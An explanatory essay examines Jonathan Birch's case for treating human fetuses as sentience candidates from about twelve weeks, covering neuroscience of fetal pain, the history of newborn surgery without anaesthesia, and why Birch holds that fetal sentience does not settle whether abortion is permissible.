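# Jonathan Birch on Fetuses and Embryos as Sentience Candidates

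## What is a sentience candidate, and why does Birch begin with newborn babies?

Nobody can say with confidence when a developing human first becomes able to feel. Scientists disagree about which parts of the brain produce feeling, and those parts mature at different points before birth. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher of biology at the London School of Economics, considers this question alongside similar ones in his book *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), which covers unresponsive patients with brain injuries, fetuses and embryos, laboratory-grown brain tissue, animals such as octopuses and crabs, and AI systems. In all these cases, people have to act without knowing whether the being can suffer. Birch argues that doctors and policymakers should regard human fetuses as possibly sentient from the start of the second trimester, at about twelve weeks, and that doing so does not settle whether abortion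 is permissible.

### Sentience and sentience candidates

Birch uses "sentience" to mean the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A creature that saw colours but never liked or disliked anything would be conscious but not sentient in this sense. A sentient being need not reason, speak, or be aware of itself as lasting through time. It could conceivably have experiences without remembering any of them. This matters for infants because some doctors once took a baby's inability to remember pain as a reason not to relieve it.

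Sentience also differs from nociception, the nervous system's detection of and response to harmful stimuli. When someone touches a hot stove, a reflex that does not pass through the brain jerks the hand away. Pain usually follows, but it does not cause the jerk. A flinch is therefore evidence of nociception, and inferring pain from it requires a further argument.

Birch calls a being a sentience candidate when the evidence about it meets two conditions. It must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore. It must also be rich enough for people to identify risks to the being's welfare and to design and assess precautions. Birch attaches no number to "realistic possibility", but he thinks a scale common in British government, on which the phrase starts at 40 per cent, is too demanding. He acknowledges that calling a possibility irresponsible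 to ignore is partly a value judgement.

The mere possibility of sentience is still not enough to make something a candidate, because on present knowledge we can't rule out sentience in anything, even bacteria. A brain-dead patient whose spinal cord still works is not a candidate, since no well-supported theory implies that a spinal cord can have feelings of its own. When the evidence is too thin to guide precautions but human activity may be doing harm, Birch calls the being in question an "investigation priority" and asks for research first.

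### What follows from candidature

Three principles connect this concept to action. The most basic is a duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, whether on purpose or through recklessness or negligence. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity causing it is indefensible, or if the people responsible take weaker precautions than the risk warrants. Birch deliberately keeps the duty minimal so that utilitarians, Kantians and followers of the major religions can each accept it for their own reasons.

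Under the next principle, which extends the duty to doubtful cases, it is reckless or negligent to make decisions that risk suffering for a sentience candidate without considering which precautions would be proportionate. People will disagree about which precautions are proportionate, but they ought to reach a decision. Finally, Birch wants that decision to be made through informed, inclusive and democratic processes, and revisited when the evidence changes.

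His preferred process is a citizens' panel of about 150 people. Scientists judge whether a being is a sentience candidate and estimate what each precaution would achieve. The citizens judge whether it is proportionate, using four tests:

- A precaution must be permissible in principle. Measures that violate absolute rights, such as freedom from torture, fail here, and so do measures that depart too far from shared values.
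- It must be adequate, meaning that it brings the risk down to an acceptable level or, where no option can, does as well as any permissible option.
- It must be reasonably necessary, so that it imposes no harms or costs beyond those needed for adequacy. The European Union's 2018 ban on three pesticides linked to the collapse of bee colonies was narrower than a ban on all synthetic pesticides, and a panel applying this test would ask whether anything wider was needed.
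- It must be consistent with the way society treats comparable risks, including any new risk that the precaution itself creates. A break with past practice can pass if someone can justify it.

Classifying a being as a sentience candidate starts this debate but does not settle it. Birch says that even if scientists found enough evidence to make dust mites sentience candidates, a panel might still conclude that no proportionate step was available. His own recommendations, including those about fetuses, are proposals for such a panel to consider. Readers who take "sentience candidate" to mean "being with a right to protection" will misread most of what he says about pregnancy.

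### The cortex and the midbrain

Birch first marks out a "zone of reasonable disagreement", the range of scientific and ethical views that policy must take seriously, so that scientists who cannot agree on a theory can still agree that something is a realistic possibility. A view needs some positive evidence to fall within the zone. There is none, for example, for the claim that antibacterial soap tortures bacteria and that soaking them in orange juice would anaesthetise them. The zone also excludes dogmatism. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Birch said that a person can reasonably believe consciousness needs the front of the cortex, but cannot reasonably be so sure of it as to dismiss the alternatives.

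Within the zone he proposes a scientific "meta-consensus", an agreement among rival theorists about which positions are live. It has five positions, running from restrictive to inclusive:

- Sentience requires brain mechanisms that only primates have.
- It requires the mammalian neocortex, the main part of the cortex.
- It requires the neocortex in mammals, but other structures can do the same job elsewhere, for instance in birds.
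- Midbrain mechanisms suffice for a minimal form of it, though only in vertebrates.
- Midbrain mechanisms suffice, and so do their functional equivalents in animals such as insects.

The list is Birch's own reading of the literature, and he reports no survey of theorists. He claims that they should all be able to accept it, even those who hope to see it shortened. For a human fetus, the five positions reduce to two, because sentience in humans depends on the cortex under the first three but not under the last two.

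The cortex is the brain's outer layer, and the thalamus, deep inside the brain, relays sensory signals to it. In a fetus, the first fibres from the thalamus arrive in the subplate, a temporary layer beneath the developing cortex. The midbrain develops earlier than the cortex. It is the top part of the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord.

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux is Birch's main example of a theorist on the cortical side. LeDoux holds that circuits below the cortex can make an animal freeze or sweat in response to danger without any feeling of fear, and that a conscious feeling arises only when the cortex processes that activity further. Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in animals, held that raw feelings such as fear and rage arise in the midbrain, especially in a region called the periaqueductal grey. He pointed to three kinds of evidence. Electrical stimulation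 beneath the cortex produces powerful, coordinated emotional behaviour in rats, while stimulation of the cortex rarely does. Small injuries to the periaqueductal grey drastically reduced motivation in monkeys and cats. Rats that had lost their neocortex soon after birth still played in a largely normal way.

Bjorn Merker reached a similar view starting from perception. He argues that a group of midbrain structures, including the periaqueductal grey and the superior colliculus, can generate conscious experience, and that the cortex greatly enriches its content. Birch compares the cortex on this theory to a computer's graphics card, because the computer can still run without the card but displays a much poorer picture.

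Defenders of the cortex such as LeDoux can accept every one of Panksepp's observations and reply that the behaviour was unconscious throughout, or that the midbrain is like a screen's power cable, which the screen needs to light up but which is no part of the picture. Blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the visual cortex, is also evidence for the cortical side. Patients report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess correctly about objects there more often than chance, apparently by using pathways through the midbrain. If the midbrain were enough for experience, they ought to see something. The philosopher Ian Phillips answers that perhaps they do, but their vision there is so degraded that they report seeing nothing. Birch thinks the orthodox reading is better supported, but he keeps Phillips's reading, and with it the midbrain theories, among the realistic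 possibilities. He told 80,000 Hours that he gives no individual theory more than a 50 per cent chance of being right. His case for caution about fetuses therefore requires only that Panksepp's and Merker's theories be credible.

Because the midbrain matures first, the choice of theory shifts the estimate of when sentience might begin by weeks. Doctors count these weeks as gestational age, which runs from the first day of the last menstrual period, about two weeks before fertilisation. A fetus at 12 weeks' gestation has therefore been developing for about 10 weeks, and a full pregnancy lasts about 40 weeks' gestation. Rules on embryo research instead count days from fertilisation.

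### Surgery on newborn babies

Birch opens his chapter on fetuses with newborn babies. In February 1985, Jill Lawson gave birth at 26 weeks to a son, Jeffrey, who weighed 680 grams, according to IFLScience's *In 1985 a newborn underwent heart surgery without pain relief*. He had a patent ductus arteriosus, meaning that a blood vessel near his heart had not closed after birth as it normally does. Surgeons operated for hours, cutting into his neck and chest and tying off the vessel. The anaesthetist gave him Pavulon, which paralyses the muscles but does not relieve pain. Jeffrey died five weeks later.

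Lawson found out only after the operation. In a letter to the journal *Birth*, which Birch quotes at length, she wrote that she asked the anaesthetist for an explanation. The anaesthetist said that Jeffrey had been too ill to tolerate powerful anaesthetics, and had in any case never been shown that premature babies feel pain. Besides raising a safety concern, the anaesthetist was treating a lack of proof as permission to operate on a conscious baby.

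Birch calls the practice widespread, and Gizmodo quotes Myron Yaster of Johns Hopkins, who told the Baltimore Sun that most adults would be shocked to see what hospitals did to children without anaesthetics. But in a letter that the Los Angeles Times printed under the title *Search for Relief From Pain* (1991), the assistant director of a neonatal unit in Long Beach, California, called it "totally baseless" to say that almost all premature babies had undergone surgery without anaesthetic until four or five years earlier. The letter is some evidence that practice varied, but its writer could vouch only for one unit's patients, so it isn't evidence that Lawson's son was a rare exception.

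In a 1987 review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Anand and Hickey traced the doubts about newborn pain to early neurological studies, which had concluded that a newborn's reactions to painful stimuli do not involve the cortex. Other writers had argued that babies could not interpret pain as adults do because they had no memories of it, or that a high pain threshold might protect them during birth. The argument about the cortex relies on the cortical theory of sentience, which is not settled. Sentience does not require interpreting pain as adults do, so the argument about memory does not rule it out.

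Kanwaljeet Anand, then a doctoral student at Oxford, set out to measure how surgery affected newborns' bodies. *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green, 1987), published in *The Lancet*, covered sixteen preterm babies who were having the same vessel tied off as Jeffrey Lawson. All sixteen received nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic gas, and a drug that paralysed them. Eight, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a strong opioid, at 10 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. The researchers then tracked stress hormones such as adrenaline and noradrenaline, along with blood sugar and related measures. The babies who had no fentanyl had significantly larger hormonal responses, and more circulatory and metabolic complications after the operation.

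Sixteen babies is a small sample, but randomisation makes the comparison between the two groups fair. The more famous finding that newborns' stress responses were three to five times those of adults deserves less weight, because it compares babies with patients outside the trial. Neither result shows that the babies felt pain, since fentanyl might have reduced the stress hormones whether or not the babies experienced anything. Anand and Hickey conceded as much about all the evidence in their review, writing that, strictly, the proper subject was "nociceptive activity, rather than pain".

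In a 2019 interview for Washington University School of Medicine's *Kanwaljeet S. Anand Oral History*, Anand recalled a lukewarm response to his research from colleagues and then a media scandal. According to Birch, British reporters at first attacked Anand as if he had withheld anaesthesia for an experiment, when he was studying a method that surgeons already used widely.

In 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Society of Anesthesiologists recommended anaesthesia and pain relief for newborns, describing them as "relatively safe". They did not need proof that newborns feel pain. A massive stress response is dangerous to a fragile baby whether or not it hurts, so people who disagreed about infant consciousness still had a shared medical reason to prevent it. Later research strengthened that reason by linking signs of pain and stress in newborns to developmental problems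 years afterwards. Birch makes a similar point about stress responses in fetal surgery. Evidence alone may not have been enough to change practice, however. Birch agrees with Patrick McGrath, an expert on childhood pain, that Lawson's campaign and the public outcry were probably essential too.

Birch faults the anaesthetists of the time for going ahead with surgery as though it were an established fact that newborns feel no pain. He does not blame them for doubting that newborns feel pain, since anyone can have that doubt. On a charitable reading, they feared that anaesthetics would kill babies as ill as Jeffrey. But they should also have asked what hours of surgery under extreme stress would do, and whether anaesthesia might make the operation safer on balance.

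The episode is a persuasive warning about overconfidence. It is a weaker precedent for acting on possible sentience alone, because the physical harm was measurable and gave sceptics a separate reason to agree. Where there is no such harm to measure, the case for a precaution has to rest on the chance of suffering.

Jeffrey Lawson's story also bears on pregnancy, because he was born at 26 weeks, when most fetuses are still in the womb. Anyone who thinks he should have had pain relief must either extend the same caution to a fetus of that age or explain what birth changes. Birch then asks how much earlier in pregnancy that caution should apply.

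## When could a fetus first feel pain, and why does Birch choose twelve weeks?

Researchers know roughly when each part of the fetal nervous system develops, but they disagree about which part has to be working before a fetus can feel anything. The table lists the main stages, with the dates Birch reports in weeks of gestation. Several of these dates come from a 2010 review by the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, a professional body in London.

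| Weeks of gestation | Development |
|---|---|
| About 8 | Spontaneous movements and reflexes begin |
| 10 to 13 | Nociceptors, the receptors that respond to tissue damage, develop |
| About 12 | The first fibres from the thalamus reach the subplate; earliest estimate for a working midbrain |
| About 15 | A more cautious estimate for a working midbrain |
| About 16 | The superior colliculus shows its mature layers |
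| About 18 | The fetus pulls away from a needle, mounts a stress response, and its heart slows, which suggests that the periaqueductal grey is working |
| About 20 | The superior colliculus is almost complete |
| About 24 | Fibres from the thalamus connect with the cortex |

The midbrain dates are the least certain. The periaqueductal grey helps to regulate the slowing of the heart after an injury, so this slowing at 18 weeks is indirect evidence that this midbrain region works by then. It may start working before it has any detectable effect, so Birch, who calls the dates "agonizingly approximate", allows for 15 or even 12 weeks.

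### Cortex, subplate or midbrain

The Royal College has long held that pain needs the cortex, but it has changed its estimate of when a fetus could first feel pain. In 1997 a working party put the minimum stage for awareness at some time after 26 weeks, as Wise (1997) reported in *Fetuses cannot feel pain before 26 weeks*. Because doctors can misjudge the length of a pregnancy, the working party advised them to consider pain relief from 24 weeks. That margin allowed for errors in dating, but not for the possibility that the College's theory of pain was wrong. In 2010 the College concluded that a fetus cannot feel pain before 24 weeks, because pathways from the body do not reach the cortex until then. Its 2022 review gave a later date but was less confident, calling pain before 28 weeks "unlikely".

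The neuroscientist Maria Fitzgerald presented the 2022 review to FIAPAC, an international federation of abortion and contraception professionals. In *RCOG update on fetal awareness*, Fitzgerald (2024) says that movement alone is poor evidence of feeling, because the spinal cord and brainstem generate a fetus's first movements without any outside stimulus. Better evidence comes from comparing how premature babies react to a heel prick and to something harmless. In babies born before 28 weeks, a heel prick produced no distinctive movements, and a nappy change had a larger effect. Between 28 and 36 weeks, a prick and a light touch set off the same muscle reflex, but at full term the responses differed. Babies' facial expressions in response to the two began to differ at about 33 weeks.

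These results make it hard to infer pain from a fetus's movements or facial expressions. They are weaker evidence that it feels nothing, since a baby might feel a prick and a touch differently before its muscles can express the difference, or might dislike both. They would also count against pain in many premature babies, such as Jeffrey Lawson, who was born at 26 weeks, well before 33. Doctors now give babies like him pain relief. *The fetal pain paradox* (2023) points out that anaesthetists and neonatologists treat newborns as able to feel pain at ages when, according to the cortical theory, fetuses cannot.

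Experiments on fetuses seem to point the other way. Bellieni and Anand (2025), in *Direct evidence of fetal responses to noxious stimulations*, reviewed 17 studies, most of them on fetuses who were having blood samples or transfusions. Doctors can put the needle into a vein in the liver, piercing the fetus's abdominal wall and its nerves, or into the umbilical cord where it joins the placenta, where there are no nerves. In most of the studies, stress hormones or blood flow to the brain rose after the needle pierced the abdomen but not after it entered the cord, though one research group found no difference between the two sites. In one study, the opioid fentanyl reduced some of these responses. Bellieni and Anand think that pain may begin at around 20 weeks, but they rate the evidence as low quality and concede that the responses could be nociception alone.

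The two sets of findings are compatible because Fitzgerald compares an injury with a touch, while the transfusion studies compare an injury with a needle inserted where there are no nerves. The transfusion studies are good evidence that a fetus's body detects damage, but they don't show whether the fetus can distinguish damage from touch or whether it feels either.

On another view, the subplate could play the role that the College gives to the cortex. Fibres from the thalamus reach this temporary layer at about 12 weeks, so if it can process sensation, pain might begin about three months earlier than the College thinks. Fitzgerald objects that the early connections are "instructional rather than sensory". She thinks they generate the spontaneous activity that a healthy cortex needs to develop, and do not yet carry sensations from the body.

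If Panksepp and Merker are right about the midbrain, feeling needs neither the cortex nor the subplate. It could begin as soon as the superior colliculus and periaqueductal grey are working.

### Stuart Derbyshire changes his mind

The psychologist Stuart Derbyshire has held more than one of these positions. In *Do fetuses feel pain?* (1996), Derbyshire and Furedi called "fetal pain" a misnomer. By 1999 he was arguing that conscious experience begins about four months after birth and depends on interaction with other people. In 2007 he told a UK parliamentary committee that belief in fetal pain was "a moral blunder", and the committee quoted him extensively. In *Fetal pain* (2008), he was still confident that the fetus felt nothing. He then served on the working group behind the Royal College's 2010 review.

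In 2020 Derbyshire reversed that position in a paper with John Bockmann. They argued that the evidence no longer showed the cortex to be necessary for pain, and that even if it was, the subplate might serve the same function from about 12 weeks. They meant pain that is "immediate and unreflective", which the fetus would feel without knowing that it was in pain. Derbyshire also sat on the working party for the College's 2022 review, which, as Birch points out, did not cite the 2020 paper.

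Much of the argument rested on three studies. Two concerned the "pain matrix", a set of brain regions that usually become active when people are in pain. In one, researchers scanned two people born without working nociceptors while applying pressure that would hurt anyone else. The pain matrix became active, although neither person felt pain. The other described a patient who still felt pain despite extensive damage to parts of the pain matrix, including the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. Derbyshire (2022), in *What We Can Say About “Fetal Pain”*, told a FIAPAC meeting in Riga that these two studies together "largely dissociate pain from the cortex".

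Salomons and Iannetti, who both worked on the first study, reject that reading in *Fetal pain and its relevance to abortion policy* (2022). They were responding to a US Supreme Court case in which Mississippi had relied on the 2020 paper. They say their scans showed only that activity in the pain matrix is not specific to pain. A region can respond to many things and still be necessary for pain. The brain-damaged patient had kept large parts of his cortex, including areas known to contribute to pain. Researchers also tested him almost three decades after his injury, which gave the surviving tissue time to take over lost functions.

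Salomons and Iannetti are right about the logic. The scans show that activity in the pain matrix is not enough for pain, and the patient's case shows that some parts of the matrix are not necessary for it. But neither study tested a person without a cortex.

The third study found that sounds produced activity in the subplate of ferrets, and that the organisation of this activity resembled that of the mature auditory cortex. This is some evidence that the subplate performs some of the cortex's functions early, as well as helping to build it. But applying the finding to human pain means assuming that it extends from hearing to pain and from ferrets to humans, and nobody has tested either assumption in a human fetus.

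In Riga, Derbyshire also offered a more positive argument for fetal feeling. A box jellyfish responds to touch with a fixed movement, which doesn't require it to feel anything. A kestrel hovering in the wind has to compare its position with the one it is aiming for, and Derbyshire suggested that this kind of control involves feeling. He said that the brainstem and midbrain can provide this control, and that second-trimester fetuses seem to show it when they guide their hands towards their eyes and mouths.

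Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong make a point about animal behaviour that counts against this in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2026), a review essay that discusses Birch's book. People stay upright through constant adjustments that are mostly unconscious, so skilled control may not require feeling. Derbyshire had doubts of his own, and conceded that a feeling nobody can find may not be a feeling.

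Derbyshire's most recent estimate is later than the one he gave with Bockmann. In *If we cannot be sure about fetal pain, what should we do?* (2026), he still accepts that structures beneath the cortex might support a basic kind of pain, but he now says the fetus is developed enough for it by around 18 weeks.

### The earliest credible estimate

Birch thinks Derbyshire and Bockmann's caution was overdue, because Panksepp and Merker had already given good enough reasons by 2010 to take the midbrain seriously. He especially objects to how the College reasoned in its 2010 review. It noted that "most pain neuroscientists believe that the cortex is necessary" and concluded that pain is not possible until after 24 weeks. Birch calls this the anti-precautionary fallacy. If most experts hold a view, that is a reason to think it likely, but it does not make the alternatives impossible.

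Salomons and Iannetti make a similar leap. They argue that the evidence is too weak to overturn the consensus about the cortex, then conclude that a fetus without a developed cortex is "therefore incapable of feeling pain". They also rely on a definition in which people learn about pain through life experience. Sentience in Birch's sense requires much less. Salomons and Iannetti themselves say that a fetus's inability to feel what adults feel does not mean that it feels nothing.

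Birch instead proposes that we start discussing precautions at the earliest estimate that follows from a credible theory and has evidence behind it. In Proposal 8 of his book, he applies this rule to pregnancy and classes human fetuses as sentience candidates from the beginning of the second trimester. He adds that the line should move if the earliest credible estimate changes. Birch does not claim that sentience begins at 12 weeks, or even that it probably does.

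To see how the rule differs from following the majority, suppose that 100 experts estimate when a fetus can first feel pain. Ten say 12 weeks, 30 say 18 weeks and 60 say 24 weeks, and each group has a credible theory. Surgeons are planning one operation at 14 weeks and another at 20.

A hospital that follows the majority does not discuss fetal pain before either operation, even though 40 of the 100 experts think the fetus in the second operation can feel. Under Birch's rule, the hospital has to consider precautions for both operations. If it treats the experts' votes as rough probabilities, the chance of pain is 10 per cent in the first operation and 40 per cent in the second. A safe precaution that adds little burden might be proportionate in both, and a more burdensome one only in the second, or in neither.

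The example also shows a weakness in Birch's approach. If one more expert offered a credible midbrain theory and an estimate of 10 weeks, the majority view would stay at 24 weeks, but Birch's line would move to 10, even though 100 of the 101 experts think that is too early. A new estimate can only leave the line in place or move it earlier, and the line moves later only if someone discredits the earliest estimate. The main protection against the line moving too early is that estimates must be credible. An expert who put the start of pain at 8 weeks because reflexes begin then would not move the line, since no theory that Birch counts as credible treats spinal reflexes as sufficient for feeling.

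Derbyshire now objects to precautionary reasoning itself. He says that it works only when the harms of acting and not acting are clearly unequal, and that pain relief has its own risks. He rejects the principle that we should treat anything as if it could feel pain unless we can prove that it can't. Birch rejects that principle too. The risks of a drug should be considered when discussing proportionality. They may justify rejecting a particular precaution, but they don't show that the discussion should start later in pregnancy.

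### Which theories are credible?

Birch's rule therefore needs a way to separate credible theories from speculative ones. He dismisses the idea that all living things might be sentient as speculative, and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why midbrain theories are not speculative too. Some scientists also claim to have evidence of consciousness in plants, and the two philosophers find it unclear what standard would count midbrain theories as credible but exclude plant theories.

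Birch can answer that a credible theory needs positive evidence about what a structure does. He gives the example of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which has about 69 billion neurons to the cortex's 16 billion. People born without a cerebellum have trouble controlling their movements but can otherwise develop normally, so policymakers would have no serious reason to act on a theory that located consciousness there because of neuron numbers alone.

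The midbrain theory does better on this test. Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026), in *When does consciousness arise?*, cite experiments in which extensive damage to the periaqueductal grey removed nearly all behavioural signs of consciousness in several species of mammal. They also cite reports of children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of their cerebral hemispheres. Some of these children respond to pain, recognise familiar people and prefer certain music. Those who think consciousness requires the cortex can answer this evidence as they answer Panksepp. Still, the evidence comes from damage to the structures in dispute, which is a reason to take the midbrain theory seriously in policy. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong are right that Birch has no general threshold, and this evidence does not supply one.

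They suggest a threshold that Birch might adopt: a being would qualify if more than 20 per cent of academics in relevant fields gave its sentience more than a 20 per cent chance. *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers 2026) gives a rough idea of how this would work. It covered 247 attendees of two consciousness conferences in 2025. Asked about the main neural basis of consciousness in infants, 28 per cent chose structures beneath the cortex and 42 per cent chose the sensory cortex, with more than one answer allowed. The midbrain view therefore has substantial support, but only 13 per cent thought that consciousness begins before 24 weeks, while 44 per cent placed it later in pregnancy. By comparison, 21 per cent said that some plants are conscious.

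The survey did not collect probabilities, so its results cannot show whether fetuses at 12 weeks would pass the proposed test. Plants might well pass it, because anyone who leans towards plant consciousness presumably gives it more than a 20 per cent chance. A headcount could therefore admit plants, which Birch wants to exclude. Using minority support to decide which views are credible also fits badly with his complaint about the Royal College, which was that majority support cannot settle which views are possible.

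### From the midbrain to twelve weeks

Even if midbrain theories are credible, the date of 12 weeks needs a separate argument that the midbrain could be working by then. Mark Solms, one of the midbrain theorists Birch cites, co-wrote *When does consciousness arise?* with Sal-Sarria and others. The paper goes through pregnancy stage by stage and finds no behavioural evidence of mental activity before 12 weeks. Spontaneous electrical activity in the brainstem increases between 12 and 15 weeks. Sal-Sarria and colleagues allow that this might suggest a primitive form of mental life, but they say the evidence "is not powerful".

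Sal-Sarria and colleagues have much better evidence from about 23 weeks. Rapid eye movements like those of dreaming sleep begin to settle into a pattern, and between 23 and 28 weeks a fetus can stop reacting to a repeated vibration and then react again to something new. By 28 weeks it alternates between active and quiet sleep. They still do not think this justifies a strong claim of sentience, and they name the third trimester as the most likely starting point.

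These midbrain theorists therefore arrive at a date close to the one many cortical theorists prefer. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, which treats consciousness as a form of animal behaviour, dates the connections between thalamus and cortex to around week 25 and the circuits that integrate information to the late second trimester at the earliest. A 2023 review by Bayne, Frohlich, Moser and colleagues, which Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers quote, starts its range of candidate dates at 24 to 26 weeks.

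Even researchers who accept fetal pain later in pregnancy doubt the earlier dates. In *Denying Fetal Pain in The Second Half of Pregnancy*, Bellieni agrees with critics that nobody can argue for pain at 12 to 14 weeks. Claims about the first trimester are even weaker. Derbyshire pointed out in Riga that nociceptors, which pain normally requires, do not develop before 8 to 16 weeks. Birch does not count a fetus as a sentience candidate before 12 weeks.

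Birch can reply that his rule follows the earliest credible estimate, while Sal-Sarria and colleagues give the most likely one and do not rule out the earlier dates. He also cites a 2021 paper in which Anna Ciaunica and colleagues reach the same figure from evidence about movement, so 12 weeks does not depend on Derbyshire alone. They argue that a fetus of that age already anticipates the results of its own actions, and that this shows the midbrain doing the kind of modelling that matters on Merker's theory. The criticism of the pain-matrix studies does not apply to this argument. However, as with the kestrel, anticipating a movement may not require feeling anything.

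The case for 12 weeks is therefore weaker than the case for taking the midbrain seriously. By 18 weeks, fetuses show measurable responses to injury that are plausibly linked to the periaqueductal grey. The evidence at 12 weeks consists of new connections, some early movement and an inference about what the midbrain might be doing. If specialists rejected both that inference and the argument from the subplate, Birch's own rule would require him to move the line later, perhaps to 15 or 18 weeks.

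## Does fetal sentience settle whether abortion is permissible?

In Proposal 7 of his book, Birch says that abortion does not become impermissible when the fetus becomes sentient, and that its ethics depends "primarily on questions of personhood and bodily autonomy". British law allows most abortions until 24 weeks, which is after a fetus becomes a sentience candidate, whether that happens at 12 weeks or at 18. Birch rejects a conclusion that some readers might draw from his view of the science, that because killing a sentient fetus is wrong, the limit should be moved to the earliest point when a fetus might realistically be sentient.

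### New evidence, pigs and cows

Birch first warns that basing the time limit for abortion on sentience would endanger women's rights, because each discovery that points to earlier sentience would push the limit earlier. He told 80,000 Hours that people who defend abortion by denying that fetuses are sentient may "get ambushed by the evidence".

Something like this has happened in Ireland. During the 2018 referendum campaign, Broadsheet's *All Things Being Equal* offered sentience as one way to distinguish an early fetus from the rest of us. It said of when sentience begins that "almost everyone agrees that it is long after twelve weeks", which was the proposed limit for abortion on request. Two years later, Derbyshire and Bockmann published their estimate of 12 weeks. *All Things Being Equal* may still be right about when sentience begins, but anyone who relies on its argument now has to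 win a dispute in neuroscience.

This danger gives supporters of abortion rights a reason to look for another argument, but it doesn't show that sentience is irrelevant, since an unwelcome limit can still be correct. Birch argues that sentience is irrelevant by comparing fetuses with farm animals. Most people think it is wrong to make a pig or a cow suffer needlessly, but they don't think its capacity to suffer gives it a right to life. If sentience does not give a pig a right to life, it cannot be enough to give one to a fetus. Farsides (2023) raised the same problem in a paper for Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, noting that we harm and kill many sentient animals for our own purposes.

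The comparison with pigs works only against people who accept killing them. Others can say that both the pig and the fetus have a right to life, and Birch agrees that this would at least be consistent. In a debate about animals, Cochrane (2026) argues in *In defence of sentient rights* that sentience is the proper basis for fundamental legal rights.

Birch's framework doesn't settle whether abortion is permissible, because its basic duty concerns suffering, not death, and a painless abortion would cause the fetus no suffering. Farsides suggests that, for people who accept abortion, sentience may bear on when and how to end a fetal life painlessly.

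### Personhood and the violinist

Philosophers have mostly argued about abortion in terms of personhood, the moral status that is usually thought to carry a right to life. In a 1972 article and a later book, Michael Tooley argued that a being has this right only if it can conceive of itself as continuing through time. Fetuses and newborn babies clearly cannot do this, and Tooley accepted that neither are persons. Many philosophers agree that personhood is what matters but reject his conclusion about babies. Some of Tooley's critics reply that a fetus becomes a person late in pregnancy, or that the potential to become one is enough for a right to life.

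Mary Anne Warren proposed five ingredients of personhood: sentience, reasoning, self-motivated activity, the capacity to communicate, and self-awareness. On her account, no single ingredient is necessary, but a person must have enough of them, and she leaves "enough" vague.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1971 that abortion can be permissible even if the fetus is a person. She asks you to imagine waking up in bed connected to a famous, unconscious violinist. He has a fatal kidney disease, and you alone have the right blood type to save him. A society of music lovers has kidnapped you and plugged his circulation into yours so that your kidneys can clean his blood. He will die if you disconnect yourself now, but will recover if you stay connected for nine months.

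The violinist is obviously sentient and a person, but Thomson thinks you may still disconnect yourself from him. Staying connected would be a great kindness, but his right to life does not include a right to use your kidneys. Thomson argues that a woman may likewise refuse to let a fetus use her body, even if it has a right to life.

Critics answer that the kidnapping makes the story resemble pregnancy after rape, and that a woman who chose to have sex bears some responsibility for the fetus's dependence on her. Thomson replies that someone who opens a window for fresh air has not given a burglar the right to stay. Critics also say that disconnecting the violinist lets his disease kill him, whereas many abortions kill the fetus directly. Birch calls the analogy controversial and claims only that, insofar as it works, abortion rights do not depend on sentience. If it fails, the fetus's moral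 status matters again.

The book relies on both personhood and autonomy, but in the interview Birch chose autonomy, saying that "the real basis of this right is bodily autonomy" and describing forced pregnancy as one of the worst kinds of coercion imaginable. Autonomy also fits better with his other views. The philosopher David DeGrazia, commenting on the book in 2026, notes that Birch endorses "sentientism", which bases moral standing on sentience. Birch told his interviewer that there is no "VIP tier" above sentience that a being can reach through intelligence, yet personhood, as Tooley and Warren describe it, looks very much like such a tier.

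Birch can reply that he wrote the book for people with many different ethical views, and that most of them believe in personhood. This would also explain why he appeals to common opinion about pigs. But the reply has a problem that the legal scholar John Adenitire identifies in Birch's proposals for animals: a search for consensus may settle on the lowest common denominator. A widely shared belief that killing pigs is acceptable can help people agree on a policy, but it is weak evidence about what we owe a sentient being.

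### Where else could a legal limit come from?

If the right to abortion is based on autonomy, one option is to set no time limit, so that a woman can withdraw her consent at any point in the pregnancy. Birch says China has taken this approach since the 1970s, though it is revising its policy. Thomson's argument does not go that far. Amos (2026), in *Decriminalising abortion up to birth is too far even for pro choicers*, points out that Thomson did not claim "the right to secure the death of the unborn child". You may unplug the violinist, but you may not kill him if he survives. Late in pregnancy, a woman can often end the pregnancy by giving birth to a living baby.

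British law bases its time limit for abortion on viability, the stage at which a fetus could survive outside the womb with medical care. Birch objects that this ties the limit to technology. The 1967 Abortion Act implied a limit of 28 weeks, Parliament later reduced it to 24, and some babies now survive at 22 or 23. Better incubators could move viability earlier still. Birch finds it hard to see why the moral status of a fetus in the womb should depend on what medical technology is available.

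That is a good objection to treating viability as the start of moral status, but it is less effective against someone who starts from Thomson's argument. Before viability, a woman cannot end her pregnancy without the fetus dying. Afterwards she sometimes can, so autonomy alone no longer justifies killing it. On this reasoning, better medical technology does make a moral difference, because it changes what a woman has to do to stop being pregnant. A viability limit would still move earlier over time, with the consequences for women that Birch fears.

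A third possibility is to set the limit where personhood begins. Birch says no existing theory is precise enough for this, and a fetus may become a person gradually. He suggests that someone could develop the idea of a "personhood candidate", with boundaries drawn inclusively, but leaves that for another occasion. This idea might bring back the danger he began with, because some people believe personhood begins at conception, and if their belief counts as reasonable, an inclusive line would have to start there.

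### How sentience could still matter

Birch says that sentience is at most necessary for personhood, not sufficient. If it is necessary, a fetus is not a person before it can feel, and an abortion before that point does not kill a person. Suppose scientists believed that sentience begins at 24 weeks, then discovered that it begins at 12. They could no longer conclude on this basis that a 16-week fetus is not a person, but they would not have shown that it is one. Evidence about sentience can therefore remove a defence of abortion without providing an argument against it.

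Birch doubts that sentience is necessary for personhood, because a being with the other four traits on Warren's list (reasoning, communication, self-motivated activity and self-awareness) might qualify without feeling anything. A fetus has at most the beginnings of self-motivated activity. If it becomes sentient, it gains one of Warren's five traits and moves a little closer to personhood, but it is still far from having most of them.

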